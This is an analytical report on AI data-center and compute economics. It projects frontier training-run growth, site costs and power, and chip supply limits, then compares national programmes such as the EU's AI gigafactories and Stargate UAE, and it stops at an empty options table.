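A gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, and frontier runs have been growing fivefold a year. If both figures hold, a site designed for today's largest run will open when the largest run is about 29 times bigger. Using the Carnegie study's times to first chips, this factor is larger in countries that build more slowly, ranging from 19 in the UAE to 280 in Germany.

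A usable projection has to account for what companies can build and pay for, as well as these growth factors. If the likely frontier of December 2026 grows fivefold a year, a run two years later would take 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 36 million H100s for 100 days. That is 25 times the capacity of the largest site now open.

### Growth in cost and power

The hardware for a run costs

$$K = \frac{C}{q \times u \times t}$$

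where *C* is the training compute, *q* the peak FLOP/s that a dollar buys, *u* the utilisation and *t* the length of the run. If *G* stands for the factor by which each quantity grows in a year, then

$$G_K = \frac{G_C}{G_q \times G_u \times G_t}$$

If utilisation and run length stay constant, the growth factor for spending is the growth factor for compute divided by the growth factor for performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending should grow about 3.4-fold a year. This is close to the 3.5-fold annual growth it reports for the cost of training runs. The match is less precise than it looks, because the 90% interval for compute growth, 4-fold to 6-fold, implies spending growth of anywhere from 2.7-fold to 4.0-fold.

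A longer run needs fewer chips for the same number of chip-hours, which lowers the cost of the site but not of the run. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

For power, performance per watt replaces performance per dollar. The next table assumes that it improves by 30% a year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in hardware cost of the site | Yearly growth in power |
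|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, run length constant | 3.4× | 3.8× |
| Compute 5×, runs 1.4× longer each year | 2.4× | 2.7× |
| Compute 2.5×, run length constant | 1.7× | 1.9× |

In 2027, training runs will probably reach their practical limit of about nine months. To keep compute growing fivefold after that, developers would have to move from the second row to the first.

All three rows also assume that number format and utilisation stay constant. If more reinforcement learning lowered utilisation from 40% to 16% over two years, the 3.4 in the first row would rise to 5.3.

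### Checking a forecast against the sites of 2026

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects forward from xAI's Colossus in March 2025, using the annual growth rates measured since 2019: 2.5-fold for 16-bit speed, 1.6-fold for the number of chips, 2.0-fold for power and 1.9-fold for cost. At those rates, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain two million chips, run at 100 times the speed of Colossus, need 9 GW of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. The paper concludes that the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, and that power would likely be the main obstacle.

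Their forecast for June 2026 was 500,000 H100e, 600 MW and $14 billion. The industry passed all three. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100e by the end of May. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 1.1 GW of power and had cost $35 billion. At the usual proportions, roughly $24 billion of that would be for servers and networking.

The table extends the same growth rates by 20 months, to November 2026, and compares the result with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

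| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend, November 2026 | Colossus 2, late 2026 | Actual ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 200,000 | 920,000 | 1,475,000 | 1.6 |
| Chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | about 590,000 | 1.3 |
| IT power, MW | 284 | 900 | 1,246 | 1.4 |
| Hardware cost, $ billion | 7 | 20 | 32 | 1.6 |

The chip count is based on an assumed 2.5 H100e per chip, and the cost is calculated at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so neither is independent evidence. The power comparison also depends on which figure is used for Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's older figure of 946 MW, power would be almost exactly on trend.

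The table uses IT power because the facility figures assume different PUEs, 1.10 for the 300 MW at Colossus and 1.4 for Colossus 2. If the table compared facility power, Colossus 2 would appear to be at 1.8 times the forecast, partly because of its higher PUE.

The forecast was too low mainly because its 2.5-fold rate covers the ten fastest systems at each date, including government supercomputers. The leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold, or 3.0-fold when the researchers used the fastest number format each chip supported. Projecting from Colossus at those two company rates gives 1.05 million and 1.25 million H100e for November 2026. The researchers had noted that company growth rates would produce a higher forecast. The remaining gap is within the error of Epoch AI's site estimates, though the surge in spending since 2025 probably explains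 some of it.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, being 1.6 times over the trend means being six months ahead of it. The 2030 forecast has therefore held up reasonably well so far, but 20 months is a short test of a projection that runs for more than five years.

### The record for a single site

Epoch AI also found a faster rate by tracking whichever site was largest at the time. That site's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and May 2026, doubling every seven months. The record for largest site passed from Google to xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in that time, and changed hands several more times between Amazon and Meta.

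The fit rests on ten estimated points. To see how much the errors mattered, Epoch AI randomly altered the capacities and dates 1,000 times, refitting the line each time. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so the data can't rule out the slower company rates from the supercomputer study.

Planned sites are a better guide to the next two years than the fitted line, because any gigawatt-scale site that will open by then should already be under construction. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its list puts Google's Goodnight site at 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids at 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028.

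Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but extending its trend line to January 2028 gives about 5.3 million H100e. Hyperion would still be 30% short of that. The record would grow about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings. It reviewed every known site that might take the record and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the 3.3-fold trend through 2028.

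### Runs are growing faster than the chip supply

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds that the computing power of the total stock of chips has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the 2023 boom. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle near the same rate.

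A run that grows fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.5-fold takes up twice as large a share of the world's chips each year:

$$s_n = s_0 \times \left(\frac{5}{2.5}\right)^n$$

The starting share, *s*₀, is 3.5% at the end of 2026. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them in that year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold, they will sell another 33 million in 2026. Allowing three months for installation, about 42 million would be running at the end of the year, and a run on the frontier trend would use 1.46 million of them for 100 days. The share would then rise to about 13% at the end of 2028 and just over half at the end of 2030, and in 2031 one run would need more chips than exist.

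The developer would hit the limit well before that, since it also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and its competitors need chips too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would reach about 80% in five years. If the world's capacity grew only 2.5-fold each year, they would get there in three years, around the end of 2028.

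Later spending figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Developers can postpone the limit in a few ways, each of which works only once. Stretching a run from 100 days to nine months cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.7, which delays the limit by about 17 months. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation delays it by another year. A company can also give the final run a larger share of its chips, which Epoch AI argued could sustain fivefold growth for one or two years after the company's total computing power began to grow more slowly.

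Single sites may already have no capacity beyond what the largest training runs need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that, up to early 2025, the largest company systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known runs required. If the largest run of December 2026 follows the trend, it will need 1.46 million H100s at 16-bit precision, which is about what Colossus 2 has (the equivalent of 1.475 million).

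### Whether companies can keep paying

The spending relation also holds for the industry as a whole. If the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending grows 68% a year. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, grew only 23% a year.

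Epoch AI extended both trend lines and expected spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, says this happened in the second quarter. By the third quarter, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was clearly negative for three of the companies.

| Company | Crossing expected by Epoch AI | Free cash flow, Q3 2026, $ billion |
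|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +18.6 |

The quarterly figures come from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Capital spending passed operating cash flow earlier than expected at Alphabet and Meta, though a single quarter can be misleading. Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of TPUs to sell, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. The underlying gap still widened, as CFi, a Chinese financial news site, reports that four large cloud companies' cash capital spending rose 108% from a year earlier while their operating cash flow rose 10%.

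These companies can keep spending despite negative cash flow because all of them remain profitable and can borrow. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion in total. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion only because suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Shareholders are less comfortable with the spending. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, describes a sharp fall in Meta's share price after seemingly strong results, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day.

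Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026) suggest the gap will grow. Between 2025 and 2027, yearly capital spending at the five companies should rise by about $534 billion and their cash flow by about $340 billion. The credit-rating agency S&P Global, which Yicai cites, expects six large builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's sites, in a programme the company announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity.

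Most of that money depended on a stronger company's promise. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and asked 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Google made similar promises for the data centers, and its parent now spends more than it earns. The case shows that lenders will finance sites costing tens of billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence that they would finance a site costing several hundred billion, because few companies could credibly guarantee one that large.

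Borrowing could not sustain the fastest growth for long either. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require total spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6–7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

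### The largest site of 2028 and 2030

The cases below describe the largest single site open at the end of each year. The 2028 cases start from sites already under construction.

- **Low:** Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100e, still holds the record at the end of 2028 because larger projects are late. Spending on the largest site then grows 23% a year, as fast as the big companies' cash flow has grown.
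- **Middle:** Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site reaches the 2,263 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects in 2028, the most of any site it tracks. With chips as efficient as Hyperion's, that is 5.1 million H100e. Spending then grows 45% a year.
- **High:** Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year from Colossus 2, the rate in the supercomputer study. This requires a site in 2028 with almost twice the planned power of Fairwater Wisconsin.

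All the cases are based on 0.44 kW of IT power per H100e in 2028, which is Hyperion's planned power divided by its planned capacity. Performance per watt and per dollar both improve by 30% a year after 2028. The cost is $55 billion per gigawatt of IT power, in line with estimates for Rubin. The last column gives the largest training run the whole site could complete in nine months, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

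| Case | H100e, million | IT power, GW | Capital cost, $ billion | Nine-month run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, low | 3.7 | 1.6 | 90 | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028, middle | 5.1 | 2.3 | 125 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028, high | 9.2 | 4.1 | 225 | 8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, low | 9.5 | 2.5 | 135 | 8.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, middle | 18 | 4.8 | 260 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030, high | 58 | 15 | 825 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |

The middle case for 2030 is close to the supercomputer study's forecast of 20 million H100e, about half a year later. The high case would cost more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026, and would probably need several linked sites rather than one campus.

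None of the sites could host a run that stayed on the fivefold trend, which would take 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2028 and 3.1 × 10³⁰ at the end of 2030. In 2028 a developer could manage it by using 8-bit numbers in the high case, or by joining several sites. By 2030 the run would be six times too large even for the high case, and 8-bit training would make up only a factor of two. Growth in the largest runs will therefore probably slow before 2030, towards the rate at which companies add chips.

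Construction times could make the low case more likely. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. But Epoch AI has since moved up its estimate for Hyperion, which the essay put at late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

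A planner who wants to host the world's largest training run at the end of 2028 should therefore look for 2 to 4 GW of IT power, and has very little time left to start. For a site of any size, it makes sense to decide first on the parts of the plan that become hard to change first. Land and the grid connection take years to secure, so they should be sized for the run expected in the opening year, with room to expand. The choice of chip can wait until the supplier's deadline for a firm order, when the planner will know more about prices, efficiency and how far the frontier has moved.

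## Sizing a national or regional programme

The largest AI site open at the end of 2028 will probably have about 5 million H100e, more than three times what the whole European Union has now. Governments that want to narrow such gaps announce their programmes in euros, gigawatts or numbers of chips, so a planner has to convert them to one unit before comparing them. Published national totals also tend to combine working sites with planned ones, and to blur the difference between the country where chips run and the home country of the company that owns them.

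### Who has the chips now

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known GPU clusters, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of world capacity below 5%. Epoch's data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the distribution as broadly representative. China's figure is the least certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats it as a lower bound because outsiders can verify few Chinese systems.

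Epoch AI released better figures in October 2026, based on customs records and China's domestic production. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records help show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American lead is growing, with the United States taking 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News.

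The choice of unit matters most for China. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to Yam News, but many are slow models. Counting gigawatts also inflates its share, because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11.5% of the world's capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. Epoch AI's newer H100e figure is twice that, perhaps because of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

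EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) gives shares for more countries. It also reports 58,000 H100e of computing power per million people in the United States and 3,100 in the EU. Multiplying by population gives about 20 million H100e and 1.4 million, which, combined with their shares, imply a world total of roughly 27 million. The table uses that total to convert the other shares to H100e. Its last column divides each country's stock by the 146,000 H100s that the example run needs.

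| Location | Share of AI computing power, 2026 | Approximate H100e | Example runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 20 million | 136 |
| China | 9.9% | 2.7 million | 19 |
| EU | 5.1% | 1.4 million | 10 |
| Japan | 1.6% | 440,000 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 330,000 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Singapore | 0.2% | 55,000 | 0.4 |
| Rest of the world | 9.6% | 2.6 million | 18 |

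No country could use all its chips for training runs, because they sit in many places and most are already busy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has 818,000 H100e. The rest of Europe's chips must be in smaller or unreported installations. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known, working major AI chip cluster.

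These shares are by location, not ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the 72% located in the United States, but the two groups of chips differ because some chips, such as Microsoft's in Sweden, count towards Europe by location and the United States by ownership.

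The same distinction applies to the rest of the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and identifies which countries occupy them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam hosts four, and its own companies hold one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself. Planners should therefore record who owns a training site's chips and who has the right to use them, as well as where they are.

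### A ranking that fails simple checks

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second, with 23.1 million H100e from 188,000 chips. That works out to 123 H100e per chip. A GB300, the best chip on sale in 2025, equals 2.5 H100e, and even Rubin equals only 8.8.

The ranking's total is also impossible. Its ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the whole world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million, which is less than the ranking's figure for the UAE alone.

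TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes projects planned for as late as 2030. The ranking most likely added planned sites to working ones. South Korea's entry supports this. The ranking gives the country 5.1 million H100e and 3 GW, although it had no major cluster in operation. Europe 2031 lists a 3 GW project there as announced. The chip counts probably stayed low because developers announce a site's power long before they choose its chips.

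China suffered from the opposite problem. It came seventh, with 400,000 H100e, behind India and France, because the list includes few large Chinese projects.

A planner can catch errors like these in a few minutes with three checks. H100e divided by the number of chips should be a figure that a real chip could reach, the national totals should not exceed the world's stock, and the planned power should be enough to run the chips. The UAE's 6.4 GW would supply 0.28 kW per H100e, while the most efficient working site in Epoch AI's data needs about 0.7 kW.

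### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU's main programme would pay for up to seven large computing sites, called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, the body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, opened the bidding on 30 July 2026 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion, and EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion from private investors.

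The call divides the money between two groups of projects, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The sizes refer to Europe's most powerful "AI factory", one of 19 smaller centres that the EU already supports.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
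| Processors at first, compared with the leading AI factory | At least as many | Up to twice as many |
| Processors after expansion | At least 3 times as many | At least 4 times as many |

The EU's share totals €5 billion, which member states have to match. Only the first phase's €1 billion is in the current EU budget. The other €4 billion depends on a budget that the EU has yet to adopt, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

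Private investors pay to build each site, and governments promise to buy computing time once it is running. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. For the EU to spend all €5 billion, the seven sites would together need at least €29 billion worth of computing equipment. That is close to the programme's advertised total, and it doesn't include the cost of buildings.

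#### Capacity

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion is $34.5 billion. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power gives

$$\frac{34.5}{44} \approx 0.78 \text{ GW of servers}$$

That is 112 MW of servers per site, or 128 MW of IT power including switches and shared equipment. The next table also prices the programme with Rubin chips, which consortia are more likely to buy for sites opening in 2028. It uses Foxconn's estimate, which comes to $53 billion per gigawatt of IT power and about $21,000 per H100e. Lot 2 sites get twice as much EU money as Lot 1 sites, so the table assumes their total budgets are also twice as large.

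| | All seven | Average site | Lot 1 site | Lot 2 site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, € billion | 30 | 4.3 | 3 | 6 |
| IT power with GB300s, MW | 890 | 128 | 89 | 179 |
| H100e with GB300s | 970,000 | 140,000 | 97,000 | 190,000 |
| IT power with Rubin, MW | 650 | 93 | 65 | 130 |
| H100e with Rubin | 1.6 million | 235,000 | 165,000 | 330,000 |

The European Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion. Under this division, a Lot 1 site would have only €3 billion, so its investors would have to put in more than their proportional share.

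The budget also looks too small for the number of chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of the largest European data center in use. If the leading AI factory has around 25,000, the official minimums after expansion total 600,000 chips across the seven sites. At the example run's cost of about $88,000 per GB300, including its share of the site, €30 billion buys 390,000. It buys only about 190,000 Rubin GPUs, though these would have 1.7 times the rated computing power of the 390,000 GB300s. A minimum number of chips could therefore lead a consortium to buy weaker ones. The Commission would get more computation for its money if it set the minimum in H100e.

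#### The opening date

EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir ofertas* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. In a second extension, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because some member states had not finished committing their money. The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December.

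Winners must begin operations within 18 months of signing, so if they sign in spring 2027, the sites should open by autumn 2028. This schedule is optimistic, because the Carnegie study's average time to first chips is 24 months even in the United States and 42 months in Germany. A consortium that already has a building and a grid connection has a much better chance of meeting the deadline.

By then, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site should have 2,263 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects the company to finish it in the second quarter of 2028. It would have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100e, some 22 times that of an average gigafactory with Rubin chips and three times that of all seven together. The gap would be wider when the gigafactories open, because they reach full size only in their second phase. To receive its full €200 million in the first phase, a Lot 2 site needs to spend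 only €1.2 billion on computing equipment, enough for about 50 MW.

An average gigafactory at full size could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. That is four times Grok 4's training compute but less than half of the likely frontier in December 2026. A European developer with sole use of a gigafactory could train a very capable model, but the model would be about two years behind the largest runs before the site opened.

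No developer is likely to get a whole site. If governments receive computing time in proportion to their payments, they will control at most about a third of an average site, or 80,000 H100e. The example run would then take six months instead of 100 days.

The programme would still roughly double the EU's computing power, as its supporters promise. But if the world's working stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 42 million H100e at the end of 2026, it will reach about 260 million by the end of 2028, and the seven sites would make up 0.6% of that total.

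### Spreading one gigafactory over several countries

The rules allow a gigafactory to operate across several sites and countries. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton to link sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and a Swedish location they have yet to choose. Nokia would supply the network.

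If the four sites shared 93 MW equally, each would need about 23 MW, which is far easier to find on a crowded grid. Serving users from four sites is simple, but training one large model across them would need dedicated fibre carrying several terabits per second. A planner comparing this bid with a single-site one should therefore ask for the bandwidth between the sites and a test result on a large model.

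### Stargate UAE

Abu Dhabi announced a 5 GW data center campus in May 2025. It would contain separately owned data centers, led by the Emirati company G42 and American partners (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). One of them, Stargate UAE, is planned to reach 1 GW, and its first 200 MW was due in 2026.

The 200 MW can power 82,000 to 98,000 GB300s if it is IT power, or 58,000 to 70,000 if it is facility power with a peak PUE of 1.4. The phase would therefore have between 145,000 and 245,000 H100e, or 10–17% of what Colossus 2 has in late 2026. An average EU gigafactory would have a similar amount about two years later.

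The chips need American licences. The US government's November 2025 approval for G42 covers up to 35,000 GB300s, which would fill 36% to 60% of the first phase. The partners need other licences for the rest, and many more for the full site. One gigawatt of facility power can run about 256,000 Rubin GPUs, equal to 2.3 million H100e.

At Foxconn's prices, the 1 GW site would cost $47 billion and the whole campus $235 billion. Alexander gives $10–20 billion or more per gigawatt, which is about what the buildings and power equipment cost without chips. Using that figure for a complete site would underestimate the cost by a factor of two to five.

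With foreign companies doing much of the building, the UAE gets large sites quickly and shares the cost, while the United States keeps a say over which chips arrive and who may use them. Whether the UAE could train its own frontier model on the campus depends on contracts for computing time, whose terms can't be inferred from the campus's 5 GW total.

### Britain and projects announced elsewhere

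Britain has about 330,000 H100e, enough for two training runs of Grok 4's size at once if every chip were available. Its planned 720 MW data center in Northumberland could cost around $40 billion, or 1% of Britain's GDP, at $55 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The site is due to reach full size in 2036. Even if all of it opened by the end of 2030, it would have 15% of the power of the world's largest site, which would have 4.8 GW under the middle projection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that France's and Australia's gigawatt-scale projects will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier.

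Several other countries have announced even larger projects. The next table lists the gigawatt-scale announcements collected in Europe 2031, with costs calculated at $47 billion per gigawatt, assuming the announced figures refer to facility power. The last column uses rounded GDP figures.

| Country | Announced, GW | Cost, $ billion | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5.0 | 235 | 39% |
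| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 | 165 | 15% |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 190 | 10% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 170 | 7% |
| India | 5.0 | 235 | 6% |
| Brazil | 2.5 | 120 | 5% |

The projects would cost about $1.1 trillion in total, more than Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the whole world to spend on data centers in 2026. Developers will probably cancel, shrink or delay some of them. Before adding an announced site to a national total, a planner should look for signs of progress that cost the developer money, such as a signed grid connection agreement, cleared land or a deposit on chips.

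### A frontier site as a share of the economy

The next table compares the largest site expected at the end of 2028, which would cost about $125 billion, with several economies. It uses rounded GDP figures and assumes that each government invests 4% of GDP a year in roads, schools, hospitals and other fixed assets. Many governments invest 3–5%, so the public investment column could be off by about a third. The last column spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment and adds electricity, for a total of about $28 billion a year.

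| Economy | GDP, $ trillion | Site ÷ GDP | Site ÷ yearly public investment | Yearly cost ÷ GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 0.4% | 10% | 0.1% |
| EU | 21 | 0.6% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 2.9% | 73% | 0.7% |
| India | 4.2 | 3.0% | 74% | 0.7% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.1% | 78% | 0.7% |
| UAE | 0.6 | 21% | 520% | 4.7% |

The EU as a whole could afford such a site, but the British or Japanese government would need about three-quarters of a year's public investment to pay for one alone. Private companies could pay for most of it, as they do in the United States, where the biggest technology companies are spending about 2% of GDP on computing clusters this year. If British investors spent the same share of the UK's GDP, that would be $80 billion a year, enough for one frontier site about every 19 months.

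GDP understates what the Gulf states can pay, because they have large savings. Alexander estimates that Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion. Before the war with Iran, the International Monetary Fund forecast budget surpluses of $158 billion for the UAE over five years, more than the cost of the site. The war makes that forecast much less certain.

A programme would need repeated funding to stay at the frontier. The chips last five or six years, but the largest site of 2028 will probably lose its lead within about a year. The programme would also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

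### Should a government build its own capacity?

The main argument for building is that if advanced AI becomes essential to an economy or an army, a country that rents it from abroad risks losing access when a foreign government changes its policy. Europe 2031 also argues that a large share of the world's computing power gives a region bargaining power, because other countries will hesitate to cut it off. It proposes that Europe aim for 15% of the world's total by 2031, compared with about 5% on current plans.

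Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 GW by then, so a 15% share would be 56 GW. The paper's forecast already includes 21 GW for Europe, and the other 35 GW would cost roughly $1.6 trillion. Over five years, that is a little over 1% of Europe's GDP a year, less than American technology companies spend relative to the US economy. The plan is affordable in that sense, but the seven gigafactories would provide less than 1 GW of the capacity it requires.

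Soumaya Keynes is much more doubtful in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026), comparing spending about €800 billion over three years on a European frontier model to a weekend jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. Only one of the 64 leading language models is European. Keynes argues that Europe already gains from the AI boom by supplying it. Dutch machinery output, for example, was 43% higher in September than a year earlier, largely because of ASML.

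Building a site at home only partly removes the dependence on foreign suppliers. The EU has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. If relations broke down, the installed chips would keep working, but Europe might be unable to repair or replace them. A domestic site therefore provides several years of security, which is more than a rental contract can offer.

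Another problem, raised by Open Future, is that the gigafactories need customers for the capacity governments don't buy, and the tender allows large global cloud companies to buy it. The services these companies run "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the rest of the site. Europe could end up subsidising buildings for the same American companies it wants to rely on less. Bidders are asked to show how they would find more European customers over time, but if those customers don't appear, the operators will have little choice but to keep selling to the global cloud companies.

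### Pooling with allies or hosting foreign companies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains, because even the United States cannot build all the world's AI infrastructure alone. They propose that allies approve each other's projects faster, coordinate investment in critical minerals and share safety research. A country with spare power could then host chips that a richer or more crowded ally pays for.

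They also advise governments against spending scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for a profitable industry. Faster permits and grid connections are worth more to developers. The EU instead guarantees purchases and leaves most permits and connections to member states. The guarantee helps a consortium borrow, but it can't shorten a seven-year wait for power in Germany.

Pooling works only if the partners trust each other in a shortage. An agreement should settle who gets the chips when several countries want them at once, and whether the host government can interrupt another member's training run. Eighteen EU countries have agreed to buy gigafactory time jointly, so they have a framework for such rules.

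Hosting foreign companies takes less public money. It suits countries that have power and land but no AI developer of their own. A government that can offer quick approval is well placed to ask for investment in the grid, tax revenue or a share of computing time in return. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could become models for agreements elsewhere if they include rules on security, transparency and accountability. Neither country is a democracy, however, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against letting authoritarian states gain the lead in AI.

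### Renting abroad, or aiming below the frontier

The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter on developing countries' access to AI, counters the case for building local data centers by noting that computing power is "highly tradable across borders". A developer in Kenya or Peru can use chips in Virginia. The United States supplied an estimated 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, which grew 23% a year between 2006 and 2023. The World Bank accepts that local data centers can bring jobs, growth and more control, but they need reliable, affordable electricity and plenty of local customers, and they can strain the grid and push up land prices.

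Distance from the data centre matters little for training, and renting suits a country that needs a large cluster only occasionally. But the World Bank notes that cloud services become expensive at very large scale over long periods, and that leading AI developers usually buy their chips. The Bank's argument for renting is therefore strongest for ordinary users and single training runs, and weakest for a country that wants to develop frontier models continuously.

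Renting chips abroad also depends on the seller's government. The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies show how quickly an exporting government can restrict rentals, though they don't apply to companies from friendly countries. A country can lower the risk by renting from suppliers in more than one country and keeping copies of its models and data at home.

The table compares the options for a run of Grok 4's size, along with a much smaller one.

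| Option | Money committed | If the United States stopped supplying chips and cloud services |
|---|---|---|
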